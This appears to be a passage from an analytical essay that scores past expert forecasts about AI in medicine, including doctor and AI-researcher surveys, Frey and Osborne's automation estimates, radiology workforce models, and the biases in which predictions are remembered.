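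Self-interest doesn't explain other results well. Blease and colleagues found no link between the GPs' 2018 forecasts and their job satisfaction or burnout. If self-interest had shaped the forecasts, GPs who liked their jobs should have been more reluctant to say that machines could do them. Kwee and colleagues surveyed doctors who would not have lost their own jobs if AI had replaced radiologists. Most of these doctors still thought that radiologists would be needed, even though some already read many of their patients' X-rays themselves. They were somewhat more willing to predict that radiologists would become redundant than radiologists were to predict full replacement, but the two questions differed too much for a direct comparison.

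Wishful thinking may have influenced doctors' forecasts about documentation, the task they most expected to lose and one that many would be glad to give up. The forecasts don't prove this, because paperwork does look easier to automate than diagnosis. But a bias towards keeping the interesting work and handing over the rest would produce the same pattern.

The other explanation is that doctors know things about their work that outsiders miss. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, a 2025 analysis of British GPs' written comments, quotes one who said that AI can't replace "the spidey sense of a GP to know that something is wrong". Such knowledge may be real, but the success of the Leeds program showed that it is a poor basis for forecasting what machines can do. It is more useful for forecasting how doctors' jobs will change, because it covers the tasks that a test of diagnosis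 leaves out.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from radiologists who also knew about AI. After Huisman and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, type of hospital and other differences, radiologists who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced had about four times the odds of expecting partial replacement and about five times the odds of expecting AI to change radiology within five years. (The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) But their odds of fearing for radiologists' jobs were less than half as high. Basic knowledge of AI, however, was associated with more fear.

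Self-interest alone would not lead the same people to expect more automation and worry less about jobs. Someone who understands the technology and the profession could reasonably hold both views, and the record so far supports them. Software has taken over part of the reading in some mammography programmes, while demand for radiologists has remained high.

Doctors who used AI showed a similar pattern in other surveys. The Australian and New Zealand specialists who used it expected its effects sooner than non-users did, but were also more likely to think their field would need more staff. In Alsalman's survey, users rated full replacement across the ten tasks about half a point higher on a six-point scale, after adjustment for specialty, sex and experience. The British GPs who had tried chatbots by 2024 were more optimistic about the chatbots' effect on every task.

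These links don't prove that learning about AI improves a doctor's forecasts. Enthusiasts are more likely to study AI and to try it, and the radiologists rated their own knowledge. None of the surveys tracked whether the same people's expectations changed as they learned more.

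## Surveys of AI researchers and estimates of jobs at risk

AI researchers know the technology better than doctors do, but surveys of them have rarely covered medicine. The best-known series includes only one medical job, surgeon, and has no question about diagnosing patients or reading scans. Most tests of the researchers' judgement therefore have to use other tasks. Economists and radiologists have instead used descriptions of the work to estimate how much of it machines could do.

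### A date for the machine surgeon

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 21% replied. Some respondents forecast when four occupations, including surgeon, would become fully automatable, whether or not anyone adopted the machines. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. On the average curve, the probability for surgeons reached 50% in 2053.

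The forecast date for a machine surgeon depends heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports median answers to two versions. Researchers asked to name a year expected an even chance of a machine surgeon in 30 years, or 2046. Those asked for the chance within a set number of years gave 50% only at 50 years, or 2066. The expected wait also varied by where researchers had taken their first degree, from about 31 years for Asia to 41 for North America and 46 for Europe.

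Only the ten-year part of this forecast can be checked so far. The median chance of a machine surgeon by mid-2026 was 10% in one version of the question and 5% in the other. It didn't happen, and autonomous surgery was still being tested on pig organs. The Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0025, which are excellent, but anyone who thought the event very unlikely would have done just as well.

The survey ran again in 2022, with 738 replies and a response rate of 17% (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The 2023 round had 2,778 replies and a response rate of 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The journal version of the 2024 paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), compares the rounds. In both later rounds, the forecast date for a machine surgeon was after 2053. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out, the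 expected wait fell by about six years among researchers who had to name a year, though the 95% confidence interval for that fall is wide, from about four months to 11.5 years.

The 2023 forecasts also contradict each other. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they expected a machine surgeon only after 2053. Since "every task" includes a surgeon's tasks, the surgeon should not come later. The 2016 dates were in a possible order, with surgeons in 2053 and all tasks in 2061. Different people answered the two questions, and those asked about jobs had to think through specific occupations first, which may have made them more cautious. A critic could quote either date as what AI researchers expected.

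Before ChatGPT, there was little sign that researchers were becoming more optimistic. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. Their predicted date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

Many researchers also seem to regard medicine as hard to automate. In the 2023 survey, they named an occupation they thought likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Health practitioners and technical staff were the third most common group, with 56 answers, behind computing and mathematics (91) and the sciences (77). Researchers may have overrated how hard jobs like their own are to automate. They also had no particular knowledge of medical work, so their answers on health jobs are weaker evidence than their forecasts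 about AI itself.

The samples are fairly good compared with those in the surveys of doctors, but they probably miss some of the best-informed people. Companies often know what their models can do before anyone else, and in 2023 the share of researchers who worked in industry was only 61% as high among those who replied as among those who did not.

### How the researchers did on other tasks

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, none of them medical. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked them after six and a half years and judged that AI had reached ten. The researchers had expected about nine. Their Brier score (lower is better) was 0.19, against 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. Levermore later changed the verdict on two milestones, which raised the score to 0.21.

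Levermore also tested whether the researchers would have done better with earlier or later dates. Lengthening or shortening every expected wait by a factor of 1.5 gave a worse score, about 0.26 or 0.27. Randomly assigning the forecasts to the wrong milestones gave 0.31. The researchers therefore had some idea of which tasks would come first, and as of 2023 their dates were not generally too early or too late. The method was rough, however. If a researcher gave an event a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, Levermore counted that as 10% at the scoring date.

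Errors in opposite directions offset each other in the total. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at playing games and controlling robots. The wait ratios for individual milestones show the same pattern, and AI's results in mathematics have since made it much stronger.

| Milestone in the 2016 survey | Expected wait, in years | When AI reached it | Wait ratio |
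|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple programs in Python | 8.2 | 2021, OpenAI's Codex | 0.6 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 9.6 | November 2022, ChatGPT | 0.7 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 8 | March 2023 at the latest, GPT-4 | 0.85 or less |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 | November 2025, DeepSeek's model | 0.3 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | Not by the end of 2024 | Above 1.5 |

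The dates for essays and translation are debatable, because the survey didn't say who would grade the essays or which languages the machine had to translate. Moving the essay date by a year would not change the direction of that forecast's error, but a translation date after mid-2024 would make that forecast too early. The error in mathematics is too large for such details to matter. The researchers also expected to wait 43 years for a machine that routinely finds and proves theorems worthy of top journals. In the 2023 survey, the expected wait was 22 years for this and 27 years for a machine that solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help.

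AI researchers have therefore predicted dates that were too late for writing, programming and mathematics, and too early for at least some work with robots. The error in their date for surgeons is hard to guess, because planning an operation may resemble the tasks AI learned sooner than they expected, but carrying it out depends on robots. Nobody asked them in 2016 when AI would be able to diagnose patients from written cases. Their forecast might well have been too late, since this looks more like the text tasks.

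Answers to broader survey questions are hard to score. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and that the share would reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year date passed in 2023, but there is no agreed list of all paid tasks to check the 40% against.

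### Few medical questions in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments should provide better evidence than surveys, because participants give probabilities that are later scored. But the most promising one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had no question on when machines would match or replace doctors. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with 80 experts on subjects such as AI and biology and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Both groups forecast many events over the following decades.

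In 2025 the institute scored the forecasts that had come due and found no clear difference in overall accuracy between the experts and the superforecasters. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI was improving, and the superforecasters' general skill at forecasting did not make up for this. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard that July. The two groups' Brier scores on this question were 0.84 and 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

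The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in 2025, regularly surveys several hundred experts. Its early questions about medicine are mainly about drug discovery, and most of its forecasts have not yet resolved. On public platforms such as Metaculus, where anyone can enter a probability, there don't appear to be enough resolved questions about doctors' work to test calibration. Tournaments and platforms therefore provide almost no evidence so far about the accuracy of medical AI forecasts.

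### Frey and Osborne's estimate for doctors

The most famous estimate of jobs at risk came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who concluded in 2013 that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines could do, but many later accounts treated the figure as a forecast of job losses.

Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database that describes the skills each job needs. At a workshop in Oxford, a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers picked 70 of these jobs that they felt confident about judging. They labelled 37 as automatable and the other 33 as not automatable.

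Frey and Osborne then picked nine skill ratings from the database to represent three obstacles to automation: skilled perception and handling of objects, creativity, and social intelligence. They trained a classifier, a program that learned how the ratings related to the workshop's labels, and used it to estimate the probability that each of the 702 jobs was automatable. Jobs with similar ratings received similar probabilities. They counted jobs above 70% as high-risk, and the 47% is the share of workers employed in those jobs.

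*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reports that the classifier gave the same label as the workshop to 81% of the jobs the workshop had labelled automatable and 94% of the others, so the two disagreed on about nine of the 70. This shows that the skill ratings could largely account for the workshop's opinions, but it doesn't show that those opinions were right.

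| Occupation | Estimated probability | What happened to the job |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0.4% | No sign of replacement |
| Registered nurses | 0.9% | No sign of replacement |
| Radiologic technologists | 23% | Shortages in some places |
| Medical transcriptionists | 89% | US employment fell by 40% from 2010 to 2016 |
| Pharmacy technicians | 92% | US employment grew from about 355,000 in 2012 to over 450,000 in 2023 |

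Frey and Osborne's 0.4% figure for doctors is mostly the workshop's own opinion in a more precise form, because physicians and surgeons were among the 70 jobs the workshop had labelled, and it had labelled them "not automatable". The figure looks accurate, and it will get an almost perfect Brier score if machines still can't do the whole job in 2033. But it covers all doctors together, with the same probability for a radiologist as for a surgeon or a family doctor, so it can't settle whether Hinton was right about radiologists.

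Transcriptionists and pharmacy technicians had almost the same estimated risk, but the number of transcriptionists fell while the number of pharmacy technicians grew. This shows that such a probability is a poor guide to employment. The estimate for pharmacy technicians could still be right, because pharmacies might employ people for tasks that a machine could do. Some of the fall in transcription happened before the estimate came out.

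In 2017, Walsh tested the weakest step, the labels, by asking 200 AI researchers and 101 robotics researchers to classify the same 70 jobs. On average, the AI researchers considered 31 of the jobs at risk within two decades, the robotics researchers 29, and readers of a news website 36.5. The workshop had labelled 37 as at risk. Researchers who expected human-level AI later also tended to consider fewer jobs at risk. A larger group of specialists would therefore have labelled fewer jobs as at risk, but probably would not have changed the result for doctors, whom the workshop had already labelled safe.

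### A task-by-task model of radiologists' work

*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) estimates how much AI could reduce US radiologists' working hours within five years, so the forecast can be checked in December 2030. The central estimate is 33%, with a range from 14% to 49%. Langlotz still thinks job losses are unlikely, because the number of scans keeps growing.

The model starts with how radiologists spend their time. They spend 66.7% of it performing and interpreting imaging studies, 5.5% choosing scan settings, about 11% talking to colleagues and patients, and the rest on other tasks and personal time. The figure for performing and interpreting includes procedures, which is one reason it is higher than the 36% found for interpretation alone at three hospitals in 2012. Langlotz averaged two studies, one of 14 Canadian radiologists and the other of a single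 trainee specialist, so the trainee counts for as much as the 14 radiologists combined. This has little effect on the result, since raising the share for performing and interpreting to 80% changes the overall saving only from 33% to 35%.

Langlotz then assigned each kind of AI tool an effect on each task and multiplied the effects together. The main assumptions for a mammogram are that software can report half of them without a radiologist and that drafting the report saves 20% of the time on the others. Summarising the patient's history saves another 2%, while sorting cases and suggesting diagnoses save 1% each. The share of the original reading time that remains is

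0.50 × 0.80 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.38

so radiologists would save about 62% of their time on mammograms. The same calculation gives a saving of about 55% for X-rays and 26% for CT. CT benefits less because Langlotz assumes that software could report only 3% of CT scans alone. One tool adds work: looking for extra findings, such as calcium in the arteries, makes X-rays and CT scans take 2% longer.

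Several of the central assumptions are generous. Langlotz cites studies in which software could safely clear "up to" 50% of screening mammograms and 40% of outpatient X-rays, and uses those upper figures as central estimates. ChestLink cleared only about one chest X-ray in twelve in the Danish test. The evidence for report drafting is a 15% gain on X-rays, but Langlotz assumes 20% for every type of scan. He relied on personal judgement where no studies existed. He acknowledges that the projected savings are probably near the upper end, since few hospitals will adopt every tool.

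The conclusion about jobs also depends on substantial growth in scanning. If each scan takes 33% less work, the number of scans must rise by 49% (1/0.67 ≈ 1.49) to keep total hours the same, or about 8% a year for five years. Langlotz notes that the number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled over the past decade, which is about 7% a year. At that rate, total hours would still fall by about 5%. Growth would offset the savings only if it sped up or if hospitals adopted less of the technology than the model assumes. With the lowest estimate, a saving of 14%, the number of scans would need to grow by only 16%.

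Scoring the model in 2030 will require measuring both the radiologist time needed for a fixed mix of scans, which tests the 33% figure, and the number of radiologists employed, which tests the forecast about jobs. If employment holds up because hospitals barely use the tools, Langlotz will have been right about jobs for the wrong reason.

### Projections to 2055

In 2025, the American College of Radiology's research institute projected that the number of US radiologists would grow from about 37,500 in 2023 to about 47,000 in 2055, a rise of 26%, if the number of training posts stayed the same. With more training posts, the rise could be 40%. The institute expects demand for imaging to grow by 17% to 27%, depending on the type of scan, as the population grows and ages. On these figures, the present shortage would continue unless the country trained more radiologists.

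The demand figures are based on the assumption that people of a given age will have as many scans as they do now. This is cautious, because recent growth in CT and MRI use has mostly been faster than population growth and ageing alone would produce. The institute's projection also does not include any large time savings from AI.

Combining this projection with Langlotz's shows how much depends on those two assumptions. If demand rises by 27% and each scan takes 33% less work, the total hours needed from radiologists would be about 15% lower in 2055 than in 2023, while their number would have grown by at least a quarter, turning the shortage into a surplus. But if scans per person keep rising as they have, hospitals could need all the extra radiologists and more. Both bodies of work conclude that radiologists' jobs are safe for now, but for different reasons, and one projection's demand figures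 could undermine the other's conclusion.

### Three job descriptions for 2035

Jan Beger, Amine Korchi and Christoph Agten have the same disagreement about demand in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (July 2026). Korchi and Agten are radiologists, and Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells scanners and imaging software. Each of the three wrote a job description for a radiologist in 2035 without consulting the others.

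| | Korchi | Beger | Agten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine scans | AI assists and the radiologist stays in control | AI drafts reports and a radiologist approves them | AI reports alone and people audit the results |
| Number of radiologists | Grows with demand | Falls, because each does more | Falls, and the profession splits into tiers |
| Job security | Strong | Strong for those who keep a job | High for an elite, low for auditors |

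Korchi expects AI to create so much demand for imaging that the profession grows. Beger expects each radiologist to produce more, so departments need fewer of them. Those who remain would have better jobs, with harder cases and more contact with patients. Agten expects a small, well-paid group to handle the hardest cases and oversee the AI, and others to do procedures that need a person in the room. Many of the rest would check AI reports remotely for little more than a trainee's pay.

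The best evidence in the paper supports Beger's premise about productivity. Besides the 44% saving in the Swedish MASAI trial, Beger and colleagues cite a British trial in which AI replaced the second reader of mammograms and cut human reading by 46%. Neither trial can show whether hospitals would use the saved time to cut posts or to do more scans. Both come from screening programmes with two readers, where work is unusually easy to save. In another study they cite, AI made some of 140 radiologists less accurate, and experience did not predict which ones. Average savings may therefore be hard to repeat across a whole department.

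Agten's version has the least evidence, because no health system yet lets AI report routine scans on the scale it requires. European rules requiring human oversight are another obstacle. Beger and colleagues also collected reactions on LinkedIn, where Beger's version was the most popular. Respondents who worked with AI in practice tended to favour Beger's or Agten's version, while those without such experience tended to favour Korchi's. The respondents were self-selected, so their reactions are only weak evidence of what the profession thinks.

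The three descriptions are easier to check than most opinions about radiology's future, but still leave room for argument. Beger calls 2035 a direction rather than a deadline, so it would be hard to say that the forecast had failed. For Agten's version, the paper's comparison table shows the number of radiologists falling, while the text says the total may not shrink dramatically. A count of radiologists in 2035 could show whether Korchi was right about growth. Distinguishing Beger's future from Agten's would also require pay figures, because only Agten expects a large group of radiologists to earn far less than the rest.

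## The forecasts scored together

Projections for 2030 and beyond can't be scored yet, but enough older forecasts have reached their dates to compare them with one another. The table below lists 15 forecasts about doctors' work that named a year or ruled the event out. It omits Maxmen's post-physician era and Obermeyer and Emanuel's "years" because they have no usable date, and the 1987 article by Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits because it made no firm prediction.

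For capability, the date reached is the year AI achieved test parity at the task the forecaster most plausibly meant. For general diagnosis that is 2023, when a Google model beat unaided doctors on written cases. If a forecaster gave a range, the ratio uses its midpoint, as Armstrong and Sotala did for predictions of human-level AI. Hinton's ratios use the five years he named first, not the ten he added.

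Blease and colleagues offered the British GPs bands of years, so their answers have to be converted into a single forecast for each task. Two-thirds thought it unlikely that machines would ever replace them at diagnosis, so the middle GP's answer was close to "never". A forecast of "never" has a wait ratio of 0 once the event happens. On documentation, 27% of all GPs expected replacement within four years and another 36% in five to ten. If answers were spread evenly within the second band, the middle GP expected replacement after about eight years, in 2026.

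| Forecaster | Group | Made | Outcome meant | Date given | Date reached | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zworykin | Engineer | 1962 | Capability, general diagnosis | 2012 | 2023 | 1.2 |
| RAND automation panel | Panel | 1964 | Capability, general diagnosis | 1985 | 2023 | 2.8 |
| Schwartz | Doctor | 1970 | Capability, general diagnosis | 2000 | 2023 | 1.8 |
| Rakel | Doctor | 1977 | Capability, general diagnosis | 1995 | 2023 | 2.6 |
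| Khosla | Investor | 2012 | Capability, general diagnosis | 2022–2027 | 2023 | 0.95 |
| Hinton | AI researcher | 2016 | Capability, radiology | 2021 | Not yet | Above 2.0 |
| Survey of AI researchers | AI researchers | 2016 | Capability, all of a surgeon's work | 2053 | Not yet | Open |
| British GPs | Doctors | 2018 | Capability, general diagnosis | "Never" | 2023 | 0 |
| British GPs | Doctors | 2018 | Capability, documentation | About 2026 | 2023 | 0.7 |
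| Erickson | Doctor | 2016 | Autonomous use, routine mammograms and chest X-rays | 2026 | Not yet | Above 1.0 |
| Emanuel | Doctor | 2016 | Job replacement | 2020–2021 | Not yet | Above 2.3 |
| Hinton | AI researcher | 2016 | Job replacement, implied | 2021 | Not yet | Above 2.0 |
| Khosla | Investor | 2017 | Job replacement | 2022 | Not yet | Above 1.8 |
| Siegel | Doctor | 2016 | More radiologists than in 2016 | 2036 | Not due | Open |
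| Doctors surveyed by Kwee and colleagues | Doctors | 2022 | Radiologists not redundant | 2032 | Not due | Open |

### The medians

The median wait ratio for capability is 1.5, so a typical advance took about 50% longer than the forecaster expected. For job replacement, the median is at least 2.0 and could be far higher, because nobody knows when or whether the replacement will happen.

| Group | Median for capability | Median for job replacement |
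|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.5 (8 forecasts) | At least 2.0 (3 forecasts) |
| Doctors | 1.2 (4) | Above 2.3 (1) |
| AI researchers | Above 2.0 (1) | Above 2.0 (1) |
| Panels | 2.8 (1) | None |
| Engineers and investors | 1.1 (2) | Above 1.8 (1) |

Five of the eight capability forecasts predicted new capabilities too early, two predicted them too late, and Khosla's was about right. These forecasts therefore don't show that experts expected new capabilities too late and job losses too early.

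All three job forecasts were too early, but no job forecast could yet have turned out too late, because machines haven't replaced any medical specialty. The two forecasts that radiologists would still be needed aren't due for years.

Comparing two forecasts by the same person avoids some of these difficulties. Khosla was almost exactly right about capability and much too early about jobs. Hinton's two ratios are the same, unless his forecast about capability covered only single findings. Together, these two cases are slight evidence that jobs are harder to forecast than capability.

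Most of the group medians rest on too few forecasts to support a ranking. Hinton is the only AI researcher with a resolved forecast, and RAND's is the only panel. The doctors' median of 1.2 combines two pairs of forecasts with very different ratios. Schwartz and Rakel, who volunteered their forecasts, had ratios of 1.8 and 2.6, while the GPs who answered a survey had 0 and 0.7. The two pairs also come from different periods, so the gap may have more to do with the state of computing in the 1970s than with whether the forecasts were volunteered.

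### Strict and loose readings

The capability median depends heavily on what the scorer thinks each forecaster meant. The loosest reading requires only one narrow success, such as the Leeds program for abdominal pain in 1972 or the chest X-ray network of 2018. The strictest requires a machine to do the whole task with real patients, without a doctor supervising or correcting it.

| Capability forecast | Loosest reading | Main reading | Strictest reading |
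|---|---|---|---|
| Zworykin | 0.2 | 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| RAND panel | 0.4 | 2.8 | Above 2.9 |
| Schwartz | 0.1 | 1.8 | Above 1.8 |
| Rakel | 0, already achieved | 2.6 | Above 2.7 |
| Khosla | 0.95 | 0.95 | Above 1.1 |
| Hinton | 0.4 | Above 2.0 | Above 2.0 |
| British GPs, diagnosis | 0 | 0 | Open |
| British GPs, documentation | 0.7 | 0.7 | Above 1.0 |
| Median | 0.3 | 1.5 | Above 1.8 |

Whether the forecasts were too early or too late depends on how they are read. On the loosest reading, every capability forecast was too late or about right, and on the strictest, none was too late. Anyone who says that experts have overestimated or underestimated medical AI therefore has to specify which reading they are using. The main reading seems the fairest, since most of these forecasters were writing about ordinary doctors' work as a whole, but it isn't the only reasonable one.

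On the strictest reading, the GPs' forecast about diagnosis is still open, and Khosla's changes from about right to slightly early. However, his upper limit of fifteen years does not end until January 2027.

The result for jobs is firmer. A generous scorer could drop Emanuel's forecast, since he reportedly said only that computers "might" replace radiologists, and give Hinton the full ten years. The two remaining forecasts would still be too early, with ratios above 1.0 and 1.8. Radiology has a record number of training posts and a shortage of staff, so it doesn't meet any reasonable definition of job replacement.

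Capability forecasts did better than job forecasts on the main reading. On the strictest reading, the two medians are known only to be above 1.8 and at least 2.0, so they don't show which group made the larger errors.

### Forecasts that have not come true

Leaving out events that haven't happened yet makes a set of forecasts look more accurate than it is. Suppose that in 2006 five people each forecast that a different event would take ten years. Three of the events happen after 5, 10 and 15 years, and the other two still haven't happened after 20. A scorer who counts only the first three would find that they took ten years on average, as forecast.

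| | Wait ratios | Median ratio | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five forecasts | 0.5, 1, 1.5, above 2, above 2 | 1.5 | 15 years |
| Only the events that happened | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 10 years |

The forecasters appear right on average in the shorter list because it omits the two worst errors. Leaving Hinton out of the medical table for the same reason would lower the capability median from 1.5 to 1.2 and leave no forecasts of job replacement.

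Looking only at failures distorts the record in another way. Armstrong and Sotala compared 15 failed predictions of human-level AI with all 95 predictions in their collection. Both sets had similar timelines for its arrival, so they thought it likely that recent predictions suffered from the same errors as the old ones. AI Impacts objects in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that predictions with short timelines fail first, so a set of failures contains too many of them.

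Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 three people each predict human-level AI, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010 six of the nine predictions have failed. Three of these allowed 10 years, two allowed 20 and one allowed 30. They average about 17 years, compared with 20 for all nine, even though people's habits stayed the same. So if failed predictions look just like the whole collection, people's habits have probably changed, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

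In radiology, too, the forecasts from 2016 and 2017 whose deadlines have passed mostly had horizons of about five years, while Siegel's 20-year forecast remains open. The resolved forecasts therefore make it seem that experts of that period expected faster automation than they did as a group. The GPs' "never" creates the opposite bias, because a forecast of "never" can be resolved only by being proved wrong. There are too few forecasts to estimate reliably how far these two biases cancel out.

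### Which forecasts people remember

People still quote Hinton's advice about radiologists, but few quote Khosla's forecast about asking a phone for a medical opinion, which did much better. A collection of well-known predictions will contain more bold failures than quiet successes. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) has this problem. It used case studies to argue that experts are generally overconfident, but overconfidence may be part of what made those predictions famous.

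Bold predictions are also more likely to be published, even before anyone knows whether they are right. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* points out that people tend to state views they think others don't share, and that publishers prefer events that seem close enough to worry about. People who expect nothing to happen often have no reason to say so. If ten people wrote books about the year 2050, those who expected human-level AI before then would discuss it, but the others might never mention it, and someone who later collected the predictions would find only the early dates.

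Collections of forecasts can leave out sceptics even when they state their views publicly. The futurist Ray Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass for a human in conversation by 2029. The collection that Armstrong and Sotala used recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's.

This problem affects surveys less, because respondents agree to take part before they see most of the questions. AI Impacts estimates very roughly that public statements put human-level AI less than a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. The gap may once have been larger. Six public predictions from before 1980 all put human-level AI less than 30 years away, but the median answer in an early survey of 63 people by the AI researcher Donald Michie was 50 years. The survey offered no choices between 20 and 50 years, so its median is imprecise. Still,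 the famous statements probably make early AI researchers look more optimistic than they were.

Most published opinion about AI in radiology was much less dramatic than Hinton's. Mulryan, Ni Chleirigh and colleagues (2022), in *An evaluation of information online on artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, searched Google for 34 phrases in early 2021, the year Hinton's five-year forecast ran out. Of the 248 relevant pages, 43% expected AI to bring radiology benefits such as more jobs, faster work or better care. Another 38% were balanced, and only 3% were negative.

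These pages are also a biased sample. Two-thirds of the commercial pages were positive, and radiologists had written 39% of the pages with a named author. A positive page isn't necessarily a forecast. But the most quoted predictions of the period are a poor guide to what most people were writing.

### How many separate judgements

The fifteen forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests. Seven of the eight resolved capability forecasts have the same "date reached" year because they all depend on the arrival of capable language models.

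AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* cleaned up a collection of predictions about human-level AI by removing duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries on other topics. It also added some missing predictions, but the total still fell from 95 to 65. Repetition had made the evidence look stronger, but the median predicted date stayed at 2030 after these changes, while the mean moved from 2040 to 2046.

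Grouping the medical forecasts has much the same effect. The resolved capability forecasts reflect perhaps four separate judgements: the expectations of the first computer era, Khosla's in 2012, Hinton's in 2016 and the GPs' in 2018. Their medians are about 2.2, 0.95, above 2.0 and 0.3. The median of these is still about 1.5, but only two of the four are above 1, so one more judgement could change the conclusion. The job forecasts amount to a single judgement about radiologists, which three people shared.

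### A panel on Alzheimer's and heart disease

Forecasts of other medical advances provide a comparison. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, revisited predictions about Alzheimer's disease and heart disease that expert panels had made in 2001 at the request of the agency that runs Medicare. After a literature search, the members met for a day, discussed each possible innovation and estimated the chance that it would be in widespread use within 20 years. The median estimate was the panel's forecast.

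In 2017 and 2018, new panels that included some of the original members rated 10 of the 17 forecasts close to correct, five directionally correct and two incorrect. This looks far better than the record of medical AI forecasts, but the criteria were lenient.

| Verdict | What was enough to earn it |
|---|---|
| Close to correct | A likely innovation had arrived or was on track, or an unlikely one had not arrived but research continued |
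| Directionally correct | The innovation had a smaller effect than expected, or met unexpected difficulties but remained an active area of research |
| Not correct | The innovation had failed and researchers had largely abandoned it |

Hinton's forecast about radiology would be at least directionally correct by these criteria, since the work proved harder than he expected and research continues. Every other premature forecast about medical AI would be too. The figure of 15 out of 17 therefore can't be compared with a count of medical AI forecasts that came true on time.

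The panels' stated probabilities allow a stricter test. The Alzheimer's panel gave each of its five innovations a 30% or 40% chance, and the judges expected none of them to be in widespread use by 2021. If the judges were right, the panel's Brier score was 0.13. That is a good score, but it reflects pessimism about a disease on which little progress followed.

The heart panel made one very bad forecast, giving a 100% chance that magnetic resonance imaging would replace the usual way of examining the heart's arteries, in which a doctor threads a tube into them. The replacement didn't happen, so the forecast has a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The judges marked it incorrect but gave the general idea some credit, because a few hospitals were using a different kind of scan instead.

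The judges also identified three important innovations that the panels had missed: scans that show the protein deposits of Alzheimer's disease, heart valve replacement through a catheter, and pacemakers that coordinate a failing heart's beats. Shekelle and Goldman suggest that the panels missed these because they lacked the right specialists. The Alzheimer's panel had no imaging expert, and the heart panel had no cardiologist who performed catheter procedures. RAND's automation panel had a similar gap, since its membership categories did not include doctors.

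The panels seem to have been more cautious than people who volunteered predictions at the time. An article from 2000 predicted that mechanical or pig hearts would be commonplace by 2009, and a well-known Alzheimer's researcher expected several drugs that slowed the disease to be available soon. Asking a group for probabilities may therefore help, but it doesn't guarantee caution. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their own predictions, which turned out to be too optimistic. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), published by RAND itself, called the method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

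Panels can also predict that change will come later than it does. According to Bauman, RAND's 1964 study forecast that the world's population would reach 8 billion in 2100, but the population reached that number in 2022. The wait ratio is about 0.4, compared with 2.8 for the same study's forecast about medical symptoms.

### Earlier scorings of AI predictions

The collection of dated AI predictions is a closer match in subject, but it is better evidence of how experts disagree than of who was right. Human-level AI has no agreed arrival date, so wait ratios can't be calculated for these predictions. Armstrong and Sotala could still measure the spread. Predictions often differed by 50 years, and about a third placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also tested the popular idea that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. They found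 little support for it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

After Grace found the error in their comparison of experts with non-experts, Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' actual fields.

| Forecasters | Expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
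| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working on human-level AI and 2051 for other AI researchers, according to AI Impacts. The groups are small, but they clearly differ. People may choose a field because they are optimistic about it, or they may become optimistic because they know more. Either explanation could also apply to Hinton, who had spent a career on neural networks before predicting their effect on radiology.

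Levermore's scoring of the 2016 survey of AI researchers is the better measure of accuracy. By early 2023, four of the eight milestones that the researchers had given at least an even chance had happened, as had six of the other 24. Levermore calculated that their Brier score of 0.21 would have worsened to 0.25 if every expected wait had been 20% longer, and to 0.24 if 20% shorter. Hinton's forecast is therefore a poor guide to how other AI researchers would have done.

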